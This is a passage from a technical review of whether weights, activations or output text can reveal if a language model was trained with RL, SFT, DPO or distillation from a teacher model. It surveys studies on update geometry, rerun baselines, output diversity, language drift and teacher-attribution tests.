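If A is (3, 0) and B is (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and the orthogonal fraction is 0.8, so two updates can have a high orthogonal fraction and still point in fairly similar directions. Unrelated updates also have cosines near zero. For two random lists of n numbers, the cosine is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.001 for a million weights.

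*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems. Every run used LoRA on the attention layers, with the same random starting values. Six of the methods are offline and train on the same stored set of answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other two, online GRPO and online DAPO, are the only ones that sample answers during training, so only they are RL in the narrow sense.

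| Method | What it learned from | Cosine with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The teacher's correct answers | 0.98 |
| RIFT | The teacher's answers, weighted by reward | 0.97 |
| Offline GRPO | The teacher's answers, scored against their group | 0.74 |
| DFT | The teacher's answers, with each token's loss scaled by the model's own probability for it | 0.57 |
| DPO | Pairs of the teacher's answers | about 0.06 |
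| Online GRPO | The model's own rollouts | 0.025 |

Dropping or reweighting the wrong answers hardly changed the direction of the update. Offline GRPO had an orthogonal fraction of 67 per cent overall and 79 to 86 per cent in the last five layers. Online GRPO was 99.8 per cent orthogonal to SFT, measured matrix by matrix, and its update was about a tenth the size of SFT's (0.30 against 2.84).

Nikolich and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling moves an update away from SFT's far more than GRPO's scoring does. This fits the idea that self-generated text matters, but the experiment didn't test that idea by running SFT on the model's own correct answers. DPO's update was also nearly orthogonal to SFT's, even though DPO trained on the teacher's text.

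Variation between random seeds is a bigger problem. When Nikolich and colleagues repeated the same training with a different seed, the two updates had a cosine of only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. A cosine of 0.07 corresponds to an orthogonal fraction of 99.8 per cent, so a second SFT run can differ from the first as much as online GRPO does.

The cause is LoRA, which builds each update as a product of two small matrices, one of which starts out random. That matrix largely determines which input patterns the update responds to. Across two seeds, the strongest input directions had an agreement of only 0.07, while the strongest output directions had an agreement of 0.99. All the runs in the table shared a seed, so the seed can't explain why online GRPO differs from SFT there, but sharing it probably inflates the agreement among the SFT-like methods. A verifier who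 trained a reference SFT adapter would not know the developer's seed, so output directions are safer to compare. DPO's output direction still differs greatly from SFT's, with an agreement of 0.11, compared with 0.97 or more for rejection sampling and RIFT.

Learning rates differed too. Changing SFT's learning rate tenfold made its update about three times as large and gave it a cosine similarity of about 0.55 with the original update. DPO's rate was a tenth of SFT's, which could explain some of its difference in direction but is unlikely to explain a cosine of 0.06. DPO also trained on about 1,800 pairs, compared with 75,000 answers for SFT. For online GRPO, the paper gives the rate as 0.000001 in one place and 0.00001 in another, compared with 0.000005 for SFT. If the lower figure is right, the gap in learning rate would roughly halve the update, and running for 600 steps instead of 1,000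 would shrink it a little more. Much of the tenfold difference in size would remain unexplained.

The model may have had little to learn from online GRPO. It solved 94.0 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, before GRPO and 93.7 per cent afterwards. Its score on 30 competition problems rose from five to six. An update that brings almost no improvement may be largely noise, which would be nearly orthogonal to any other update. The online DAPO run is consistent with this. Its update was 99.5 per cent orthogonal to SFT. If RL had a characteristic direction, the DAPO and GRPO updates should have shared it, but their cosine was −0.16, so they pointed slightly away from each other.

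### Updates that teach nothing

LoRA's random start doesn't affect full fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's own weights. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fully fine-tuned two small models separately on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code, and tested whether the shape of the update revealed the training data. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the shape didn't distinguish the three datasets. Stable rank, which is low when a few directions dominate the update, was between 0.093 and 0.097 of its maximum for all three, compared with 0.436 for a random matrix. Counting an update's directions, which had already failed to tell RL from SFT, barely separated even the instruction update (97 per cent of full rank) from noise (99.6 per cent).

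Altaf's most useful control compares two DPO models. One was trained on 10,000 real preference pairs, and the other on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of them, which left no consistent preference to learn. On held-out pairs, the first model favoured the preferred answer 65 per cent of the time and the second 51 per cent, which is chance. Yet the two updates were the same size and almost the same shape, with stable ranks of 0.053 and 0.055. Their strongest directions overlapped by 0.27, compared with 0.28 for two runs on real preferences, although the real and swapped runs shared the unswapped half of their data. The weights may therefore reflect the procedure and the text but almost nothing of what the model learned from the preferences. The equivalent control for RL would assign rewards at random.

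Two other experiments come closer to comparing RL with SFT on equal terms. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues trained one model with GRPO and, separately, with SFT on the same maths problems, with similar settings. Both methods made their largest changes to the query and key matrices, which determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. SFT made larger changes than GRPO and also affected the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network more. This is a difference of degree, so a verifier would have to know how much training to expect before drawing conclusions from it.

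Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared PPO, DPO and reward-ranked fine-tuning, a form of rejection sampling, all starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same data. PPO disturbed the query matrices most noticeably, rejection sampling disturbed the feed-forward layers, and DPO disturbed little. The contrast between PPO and rejection sampling would be useful to a verifier because rejection sampling and RL are closely related. But the comparison has only one model per method, so it doesn't show whether a second PPO run would disturb the query matrices again.

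### Measuring against reruns

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) focuses on reruns and examines activations instead of weights. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder came from Qwen-Scope, an existing set that other researchers had trained only on the base model, Qwen3-1.7B. It had 32,768 features per layer, with 50 active at a time.

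From these features they built a co-activation graph. They ran the model on 500 passages of general text and recorded which features were active in layer 14 and which in layer 22. For each pair of features, one from each layer, they multiplied the two strengths and averaged the result over the passages. The 10,000 strongest pairs are the edges of the graph. The distance between two models' graphs is

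D = 1 − (edges in both graphs) / (edges in at least one graph)

After 29 steps of SFT, the graph was 0.057 to 0.061 away from the base model's, so about 300 of its 10,000 edges had changed. But SFT runs that differed only in seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, or about 185 edges. Someone who compared the base with a single SFT model would therefore attribute many changes to SFT that a second run would not reproduce.

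The rerun band is the range of distances between pairs of reruns. A trained model falls outside the band if it is further from the base than any two reruns are from each other.

| Training | Between reruns | From the base | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
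| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT stands out clearly, DPO is at the edge of its band, and this light GRPO training doesn't show at all, even though it improved the models' accuracy on function calling, the task they trained on. GRPO training also ran longer than SFT and updated every weight, whereas SFT used LoRA and trained only 0.37 per cent as many. However, the measurements used general text, so they could have missed a change confined to function calling.

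Chen, Le and colleagues note that falling inside the band doesn't rule out a trace of GRPO. If each GRPO run had moved away from the base in its own random direction, the runs should have ended up further from one another than from the base. They ended up about as far from one another as from the base, so part of the change may be common to all of them, which the test isn't designed to detect.

The test also has a limit that no effect, however large, can overcome. Suppose that training changes the graph no more than a rerun does. The base is then just one more member of a group of k + 1 checkpoints, with nothing to set it apart from the k trained ones. The test looks for an odd one out, a checkpoint that is further from each of the others than any two of the others are from each other. A group can contain only one. If the base were the odd one out, it would be further from run 2 than run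 1 is; if run 1 were, it would be further from run 2 than the base is; and both can't be true. Each of the k + 1 checkpoints is equally likely to be the odd one out, so the probability that the base takes that place by luck is at most

p = 1 / (k + 1)

Four reruns can therefore do no better than 1 in 5, even if the base is a hundred times further away than the reruns are from each other. Reaching the conventional 5 per cent threshold takes 19 reruns. Counting the 171 pairs among 19 runs doesn't help, because the pairs share runs and so aren't independent. Chen, Le and colleagues later trained 20 SFT models, and all of them fell outside the band, which brings the bound to 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent. The argument simplifies by treating the base as interchangeable with its descendants, although every run started from it.

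Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, all four SFT models were further from the base than all four DPO models. The probability of a complete separation in either direction by chance is 1 in 35 (2 of the 70 ways to split eight models into two groups of four). But DPO's learning rate was a tenth of SFT's, which may explain the result. The SFT signature could also come partly from the narrow training set, which had only 900 function-calling examples. Earlier work cited by Chen, Le and colleagues found that mixing general text into such a set largely removes the bias it leaves in activations.

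The same study ruled out two apparent signs of post-training. The first was that edges in the GRPO model's graph were heavily concentrated on a few features. The base model had had no RL, and its graph was just as concentrated. In that graph, 1 per cent of the active features in the later layer received 42.7 per cent of the weight. The second was that DPO's trace seemed to grow steadily with training in an earlier version of the analysis, with 0, 2 and then 4 of the 4 models outside the band. That version had mixed GPU types, and building the same model's graph on a different type of GPU moved it about as far as changing the seed did. The trend disappeared when the researchers rebuilt every graph on one type, and they withdrew the claim.

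### Features and pathways

Other studies of activations report sharper contrasts between SFT and RL, without reruns to compare them with. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of several models at once. The models share one dictionary, but each has its own output pattern for every feature. The relative size of those patterns shows whose feature it is:

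score = (size in trained model) / (size in base model + size in trained model)

A feature that both models use equally scores 0.5, and one that only the trained model uses scores 1. In two Qwen models and a Llama model, most features scored near 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT also produced a substantial number above 0.8, while RL produced few. The 50 features most specific to the SFT model stayed much the same throughout training, whereas the RL model's top 50 kept changing until near the end. (If hardly any features stand out, a ranking of the top 50 is mostly a ranking of near-ties, which would also reshuffle easily.)

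The differences Shi and colleagues found between SFT and RL can't be attributed to the training method alone, although they gave both methods the same maths problems for that purpose. The learning rate was 0.00005 for SFT, 50 times the 0.000001 used for RL, and SFT imitated a larger model's reasoning while RL used the model's own. SFT produced many new features, which we'd expect from large steps towards another model's style, whatever the objective.

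The same study identified 50 features in one Qwen model that seem to help RL's gains carry over to other subjects. Depending on the test, forcing these features to a high value in the base model let it answer 21 to 38 per cent of the questions that only the RL model had got right. Because the features already exist in the base model, finding them in a finished model would not show that it had been trained with RL.

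Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, estimated how much a model's loss would change if each connection between its layers were removed, and called the average size of that effect activation intensity. In DeepSeek's maths model, GRPO raised the intensity by 4 to 19 per cent on one set of problems, depending on how much of each response they analysed, but on a second set intensity fell at three of the four lengths analysed. Across models, they found that PPO and GRPO generally strengthened the connections and spread activity over more of them, while DPO had weak or inconsistent effects.

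However, that comparison uses a different model for each method. The PPO example is a Mistral model and the DPO example is a Qwen model, so a difference between them could come from the model rather than the training method. All the starting models had already been through SFT, and the study doesn't test whether a further round of SFT would also have raised the intensity.

How far training has gone may matter more than the method. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) tracked the attention heads a model used for old tasks as it learned a new one. SFT and RL disturbed these heads about equally when the model had adapted only a little, but SFT disturbed them more when the model had adapted a lot. The RL model's outputs had a larger KL divergence than the SFT model's, the reverse of what Shenfeld and colleagues found, so a small KL divergence isn't a reliable sign of RL either.

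Unequal learning rates confound these studies, as they did the counts of changed weights. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), SFT's learning rate was 20 times DPO's, adding to the examples of 10-fold and 50-fold gaps above. Even among preference and RL methods, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) used rates that differ by a factor of ten. Researchers choose a rate at which each method trains well, which is reasonable for producing a good model but makes the methods harder to compare.

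### Stacked stages

Commercial models go through SFT, preference training and RL in turn, often more than once. Altaf measured the weight changes from each stage in OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model with public checkpoints after each one. SFT changed the weights by 9.8 per cent of their size, while DPO (the preference-training stage) and RL each changed them by less than half a per cent. The DPO and RL updates had nearly the same stable rank, 0.012 and 0.013, so that measure would not distinguish them. Much of both updates may have been rounding error. In a deliberately generous simulation of bf16 rounding, only 13 per cent of the directions in the DPO update and 3 per cent of those in the RL update were stronger than anything rounding alone could produce.

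The activation results for Tülu 3 are similar. Chen, Le and colleagues found that the graphs before and after SFT had a similarity (1 − D) of 0.67, and those before and after DPO had a similarity of 0.80. The final RL stage has two versions. The PPO version had a similarity of 0.96 to the DPO model, and the GRPO version had 0.91. The two RL versions had a similarity of 0.90 to each other, so the GRPO version was about as similar to the PPO version as to the DPO model. By the argument about reruns, a single pair of runs cannot bring the probability below 1 in 3.

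A verifier who lacked the checkpoint from just before RL might think of recreating it by repeating the SFT stage. This would work only if the repeat were extraordinarily exact. Suppose two SFT runs each moved OLMo's weights by 9.8 per cent and their updates had a cosine of 0.99, far closer than any pair of seeds above. The two results would still differ by

9.8% × √(2 × (1 − 0.99)) ≈ 1.4%

which is nearly three times the most that RL moved the weights. The error in the recreated checkpoint would swamp the RL update.

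Reference directions don't carry over between pipelines either. An RL update is almost orthogonal to the preceding SFT update, but Qi and colleagues warn that this proves little, because random updates would also be almost orthogonal. They also found that SFT and RL updates were considerably more aligned when both started from the same base than when RL followed SFT, so an RL run straight from the pretrained model is a poor guide to what RL does after SFT. Directions also differ between tasks. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, the RL updates for different tasks had an average cosine of about 0.00001, roughly what chance would give in a model with several billion weights.

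### Finding a missing base checkpoint

A verifier may not know which base a finished model came from, or may have reason to doubt the developer's account. It is easy to choose the wrong base and hard to notice the mistake. Before comparing each pair of checkpoints, Altaf computed the cosine between their full sets of weights. It was 0.99 or more for ordinary post-training and between 0.20 and 0.60 for very heavy specialist training. But the cosine between OLMo 2 1B's SFT model and the main published version of its base was 0.00, which showed that the two were unrelated. The true parent was the final checkpoint from one of three late pretraining runs, stored on a side branch of the same repository. Its cosine with the SFT model was 0.995.

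Subtracting the wrong base would have produced an update that looked plausible. The false update had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the real one's 0.080, and both were far below the 0.336 of random noise. A verifier who did not check the base could therefore have mistaken the false update for the effect of a real training stage.

When the candidates are less obvious, lineage methods can narrow them down from the weights alone. Chen, Shang and Liu measure the size of every weight matrix and record how it changes from the first layer to the last. They correlate the profiles of two models, stretching one if the models have different depths. Across more than 110 pairs of open models, those with a common base scored close to 1. The score perfectly separated them from pairs that only shared a product series, such as a 3-billion and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, which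 come from one company but differ in architecture and pretraining data, averaged 0.48. Three older methods also recognise a common base reliably, so this task looks largely solved for models whose developers haven't tried to disguise them.

Identifying a model's family is easier than identifying the right checkpoint within it, because pairs with a common base all score around 0.998, however much post-training separates them. For finer distinctions, Chen, Shang and Liu compare the 256 strongest output directions of each matrix and average the worst matches. This alignment score between Llama-3.1-8B and its fine-tuned versions fell from 0.976 with a tenth of one instruction dataset to 0.889 with all of it. The score was 0.823 between Qwen2.5-7B and its official instruction-tuned version, and 0.208 for the equivalent pair of Qwen3-4B models.

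A verifier could use the score to pick the nearest of several candidates, but the score doesn't show whether the remaining distance came from SFT, preference training or RL. Lineage methods also can't find a checkpoint that the developer never released, and developers often don't release the one from just before RL. Without that checkpoint, a verifier who uses activations will mostly measure traits of the base model, as the concentrated graph in Qwen3-1.7B showed.

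### Classifiers for the training method

A classifier that could label an unfamiliar model's training method would avoid many of these difficulties. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) describes the closest thing to one. Paul made 38 adapters for one Llama model, some with SFT on approved responses, some with DPO on deliberately reversed preferences, and some by calculating a change in behaviour and writing it into the adapter without training. A simple classifier then took the strength and direction of each adapter's main patterns as input.

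The classifier separated SFT from DPO adapters with an AUC of 1.00, but the test set had only two to five adapters of each kind. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The SFT and DPO adapters also pushed the model towards opposite behaviour, and the classifier was just as good at telling apart two sets of DPO adapters that differed only in which preferences Paul had reversed. It may therefore have been detecting the behaviour the adapters produced as much as the method Paul used to train them.

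The classifier failed completely on calculated adapters, which were made by a method absent from its training data. Trained to distinguish DPO adapters from SFT ones, it rated every calculated adapter as more normal than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. This is an extreme case, because the calculated adapters made the model produce gibberish, but Paul reasonably concludes that such a monitor needs separate calibration for each training method. That is a problem when the verifier is trying to identify the method.

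The subject of a model's training data seems easier to recover than the training method. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise the subject of an adapter's training data, and the classifier worked on datasets it had not seen. Activations and generated text were better evidence than statistics of the weight delta. All the adapters came from one base model.

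As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a classifier that can label an unseen released model as a product of SFT, preference training or RL. Building one would require training many base models with each method, at overlapping learning rates and with several seeds, then testing the classifier on base models left out of its training set.

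## Whether low diversity and reasoning style point to RL or to imitation

A verifier who can't examine a model's weights can still examine its text. RL can make a model give nearly the same answer each time someone asks the same question. It can also make the model reason at length, stop to check itself, and sometimes mix languages or use words oddly. Both traits have a reputation as marks of RL, but SFT can produce them too, especially when the training examples come from a model that has itself been through RL.

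### Measuring variety across answers

A model can have high token entropy, with several plausible words to choose from at every step, and still make the same point in every answer. Studies of diversity therefore sample several answers to the same prompt and compare the full answers.

The simplest comparison is lexical. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) counts the different short word sequences in the answers and divides by the number expected from random draws, so that longer answers don't score low just because they repeat common words.

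Embedding-based measures compare meanings instead. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The score is the average of 1 − cosine similarity over all pairs of answers, so it is 0 when all the answers are identical.

The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. For K answers, a researcher fills a K-by-K grid with the cosine of every pair, divides the grid by K and finds its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which add up to 1 and show how the answers cluster. Then

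Vendi score = exp( −[ λ₁ log λ₁ + λ₂ log λ₂ + … ] )

Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen completely unrelated ones score 16. Two answers with a cosine similarity of 0.6 give eigenvalues of 0.8 and 0.2, and score about 1.65.

The choice of diversity measure can reverse the result. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories by OLMo 3, a fully open model, before and after post-training for reasoning. The lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The post-trained model told more similar stories in more varied wording, so a verifier who used only the lexical score would have concluded that post-training increased diversity.

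### The stage at which answers converge

Early research attributed much of the loss of diversity to RLHF. As Karouzos and colleagues recount, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts. Later studies attributed sameness in storytelling to DPO and sameness in reasoning to SFT. These studies used different models and data, so it was hard to separate a method's effect from that of its training data.

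OLMo 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released a checkpoint after every stage. Karouzos and colleagues followed three lines of training from one 7-billion-parameter base model. The Think line begins with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and RLVR. The Instruct line also uses SFT, DPO and RLVR, but its SFT examples omit the reasoning and come from more sources, including several GPT models. RL-Zero applies RL directly to the base model. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and removed any reasoning before comparing the answers. The table gives the embedding score after each stage as a share of the base model's score.

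| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

The Think model had the same diversity before RL as at the end of training. A verifier therefore couldn't use diversity to tell the two checkpoints apart, and the likelihood ratio for RL would be about 1.

Karouzos and colleagues report a 38 per cent loss of diversity at the Instruct line's SFT stage, measured from the base model. But that stage started from the Think model after SFT, which had already fallen to 38 per cent of the base's diversity, so Instruct SFT raised diversity from 38 to 62 per cent of the base level. The only large fall within the Instruct line came from DPO.

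RL had mixed effects. In the Think line, it slightly increased variety of meaning on most tasks but made the wording more uniform. In the Instruct line, it reduced variety a little on average, but on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it removed 37 per cent of the base model's diversity, the largest loss from any single stage other than SFT. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the reward concentrated probability on the dominant correct method, as we would expect when a checker supplies the score and one standard solution works. But SFT alone left the Think model with only 36 per cent of the base model's diversity on the same problems, so a low diversity score on GSM8K doesn't point to RL either.

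RL-Zero suggests that RL needn't narrow a model's answers much, and that the amount of narrowing depends on the reward. A version rewarded for following instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity, compared with 88 per cent for one rewarded for working code. But these RL runs may have had little effect, since the RL-Zero models got 50 to 61 per cent of GSM8K problems right on the first attempt and the base model got 56 per cent. A run that made the model much more reliable might also have made its answers more alike.

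Some of the lost variety is just lost mistakes. The base model got about half of its 16 GSM8K answers right, and wrong answers can differ in many ways, while the finished Think and Instruct models got about 15 right. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with correct answers only. On a test of instruction-following, 83 per cent of the drop in diversity remained. On maths it was 57 to 64 per cent, and on one coding test less than 10 per cent. A verifier who skipped this step could mistake competence for narrowing. (The study has one training run per stage, so it can't show how much these figures would vary with a different seed.)

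How varied a finished model's solutions are also depends on SFT choices made before RL. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared models that were trained on either more varied or less varied solutions in SFT and then went through the same GRPO recipe. For OLMo 3 7B, the model trained on more varied solutions solved 16.9 percentage points more of the problems in unfamiliar environments when given eight attempts at each.

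### Sameness without RL

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that SFT brings out a sameness that was already there rather than creating it. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at two sizes each. For most requests, the average cosine similarity between answers was already above 0.7 after SFT, and DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly. The ranking of requests by how uniform their answers were also changed little from stage to stage, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99.

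They then looked for the same habits in models with no post-training. When they asked the Llama 3.1 8B base model to complete a metaphor about time, its answers varied widely. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt, it compared time to a river in 87 per cent of samples. The OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 per cent of samples, respectively. A few words of assistant-like text were enough to produce much of the sameness people associate with assistants.

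Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify such preferences but not introduce them. In their experiments, adding one example that used a model's favourite comparison raised that comparison's frequency to between 48 and 92 per cent, whereas one example comparing time to a sandwich had no lasting effect. But five to seven copies of an implausible comparison were enough to teach it, so the claim that SFT cannot introduce preferences is too strong. The metaphors also cover only five topics. A recent base model may also have picked up assistant-like habits from assistant-written text in its pretraining data, a possibility they raise for Qwen3. Even with these caveats, sameness is not a sign of RL, because the base models had not themselves been trained with RL.

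Sameness of opinion is no better as a marker of RL. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of everyday dilemmas, such as individual choice over loyalty to a group. SFT, DPO and RLHF all made that side dominate on new topics and made the models worse at arguing or choosing the other side on request. SFT did so within a small fraction of one pass through the data. The RLHF arm computed its average reward exactly over the answer options instead of sampling answers, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of on-policy data. It does show that imitation alone can make a model both one-sided and hard to steer.

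### How RLVR shapes reasoning

The case for reasoning style is initially stronger, because there is a well-documented example of RL producing it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had no SFT on worked solutions before its RL. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the model put its reasoning between the required tags. During training, the model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and its score on a set of competition maths problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" jumped.

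Even if the reward doesn't directly depend on length or self-checking, both can spread if they are correlated with success. Suppose that 30 per cent of a model's rollouts include a self-check, and that 60 per cent of those pass, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. Self-checks then appear in 39 per cent of the passing rollouts. If each round of training made the model's rollouts match the mix among those that had just passed, and the pass rates stayed the same, the share with self-checks would reach 49 per cent after two rounds and 96 per cent after ten. Real training moves in the same direction, but in much smaller steps. It also reinforces everything else in a successful rollout, so a pointless habit can spread alongside a useful one.

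Response length is a poor guide to how much RL a model has had, because developers cap it. When DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after about 8,200 steps, both response length and accuracy jumped.

Developers can control language mixing just as easily. R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning, which DeepSeek attributes to its multilingual pretraining. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. R1 went through two stages of RL, so tidy reasoning in a single language is not evidence that a developer skipped RL.

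### When language drifts

Odd wording seems harder to explain by imitation, since few people would choose to teach it. In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, asked when RLVR pushes a model's reasoning away from ordinary language. They define drift as

drift = average over prompts of KL( human ‖ model )

where "human" stands for the probabilities with which people would write each piece of reasoning and answer. Nobody can compute this directly, but it can support proofs.

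They prove three results. First, for any starting model, RLVR allows sequences of checkpoints along which the reward never falls but drift grows without bound, because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. Second, drift under SFT has a finite limit, which depends on the starting model and the training data, because giving almost no probability to the training text would raise the loss. Third, capping drift during RLVR also caps the reward a model can reach.

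The proofs concern what could happen, and Sullivan and Koller point out that a particular SFT run could still drift further than a particular RLVR run. The definition of drift also covers more than odd language. If people get a problem right 90 per cent of the time, a model that writes normal English but gets it right 99.9 per cent of the time has a drift of about 0.37 from its answers alone. At 99.9999 per cent, the drift is about 1.06, and it keeps growing as errors become rarer. The third result therefore partly reflects the difference between perfect accuracy and human accuracy. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift it requires can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that changing which answer follows from the same reasoning still changes the meaning.

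Their experiments measure something closer to readability. They trained three small base models on GSM8K with either SFT on worked solutions or DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using five seeds for each. Three other small models then read part of each solution, without seeing the question, and guessed which answer the writer would give. Reasoning counted as more legible when these guesses were more accurate. In a second test, the readers were the other four models trained from the same base with the same method. The table compares checkpoints with similar accuracy where possible, and a negative number means that RLVR reasoning was harder to follow than SFT reasoning.

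| Base model | Base accuracy | Legibility to other models | Legibility to sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | +0.01 | +0.39 |

Drift appeared in the two models that could hardly do the task before training. Qwen could often already produce the right answer, and much of what it learned was to stop writing after giving it. Sullivan and Koller conclude that RLVR causes drift when the model has to discover new behaviour, but not when it can draw on behaviour the base model already has. This would fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that RL tends to keep a model close to its starting point where possible.

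The explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to settle it. Only Qwen was familiar with the task, and it came from a different family from the other two, so some other feature of Qwen could be responsible. The readers were also tiny models, and text that is hard for them to process might not confuse a person. The second test may be more important for detection. Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR had more trouble following their siblings' reasoning than SFT models did, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. If so, a verifier couldn't search for a standard list of odd phrases.

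Stronger examples come from frontier models. Sullivan and Koller reproduce reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5, collected during an evaluation by the testing organisation METR, that includes fragments such as "Ear illusions." and "But forging above". They also describe Jose's (2025) finding that reasoning models sometimes write illegible passages within otherwise valid reasoning. Removing those passages considerably reduced performance, so the models apparently made some use of them. These examples fit the idea that drift comes from RL on hard new tasks, but the developers haven't released the checkpoints that would show when the drift began.

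### The same style without any RL

The strongest objection to treating reasoning style as a marker of RL is that a model can copy it. DeepSeek used R1's output to fine-tune smaller Qwen and Llama models, and these R1-distilled models learned to reason at length through SFT alone. OLMo 3's Think model also learned to reason at length from millions of examples of other models' reasoning before its own RL began.

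SFT raises the probability of every token in its examples, including each "wait" and each change of approach, so a student picks up its teacher's habits whether or not they help. The limit that Sullivan and Koller prove for SFT does little to prevent this, because it depends on the training data. If the teacher's language has drifted, the student lowers its loss by imitating that drift.

Long, self-checking reasoning may help distinguish RL-trained models from models that learned only from short human-written answers, but not from models that learned from R1's reasoning. A verifier who sees this style therefore needs to know whether the model was trained on another model's outputs, and researchers have developed several tests for that.

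### Testing for a teacher

*Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that neither the similarity of two models' outputs nor how well one model predicts the other's text could reliably identify a student model's teacher. Replacing words with their parts of speech and looking for recurring sequences, such as a determiner, an adjective and a noun, worked better. With five possible teachers, this method was far more accurate than the 20 per cent expected from guessing, but still far from perfect.

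Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, developed this idea into a test called SCOUT, which needs only text. The verifier gives the same prompts to the suspect model and to every candidate teacher, and counts sequences of three to five parts of speech in the answers. Averaging the counts gives each candidate a profile. After dropping the 15 per cent of patterns that vary least between candidates, the verifier measures how far the suspect's answers lie from each profile and computes

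Z = (suspect's average distance − other candidates' average distance) / spread of the other candidates' distances

The candidate with the lowest Z is the most likely teacher. For example, if the suspect's average distance from R1 is 0.30, and the other candidates' average distance from R1 is 0.45 with a spread of 0.10, Z is −1.5. The correction matters because some models write so typically that almost everything looks close to them.

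Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on two R1-distilled models and 12 public models that other developers had built from them with further training. For ten of the 12, that training used rewards or self-play and no new text from R1. On each of four sets of prompts, SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 14 models and correctly gave a different answer for the two original Qwen models. With only five maths prompts, it was still right about an average of 10.7 of the 12.

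R1's grammatical habits therefore appeared at SFT and persisted through later RL. The later training didn't consistently strengthen or weaken them. On one set of maths prompts, they were stronger than in the distilled parent in seven of the 12 models, but on another set they were stronger in only three. A verifier could learn a lot about the teacher from these habits, but almost nothing about whether RL followed SFT.

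Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, use token probabilities instead. Their test asks how much more predictable a candidate teacher's text became between an earlier checkpoint and the suspect model:

score = (average surprise under the earlier checkpoint) − (average surprise under the suspect model)

where surprise is the negative log-probability per token. Training on a teacher's text should raise that teacher's score the most. In controlled tests, the method could identify the teacher after as few as 32 training examples. It also picked R1 out of ten candidates for all seven real models known to have learned from it.

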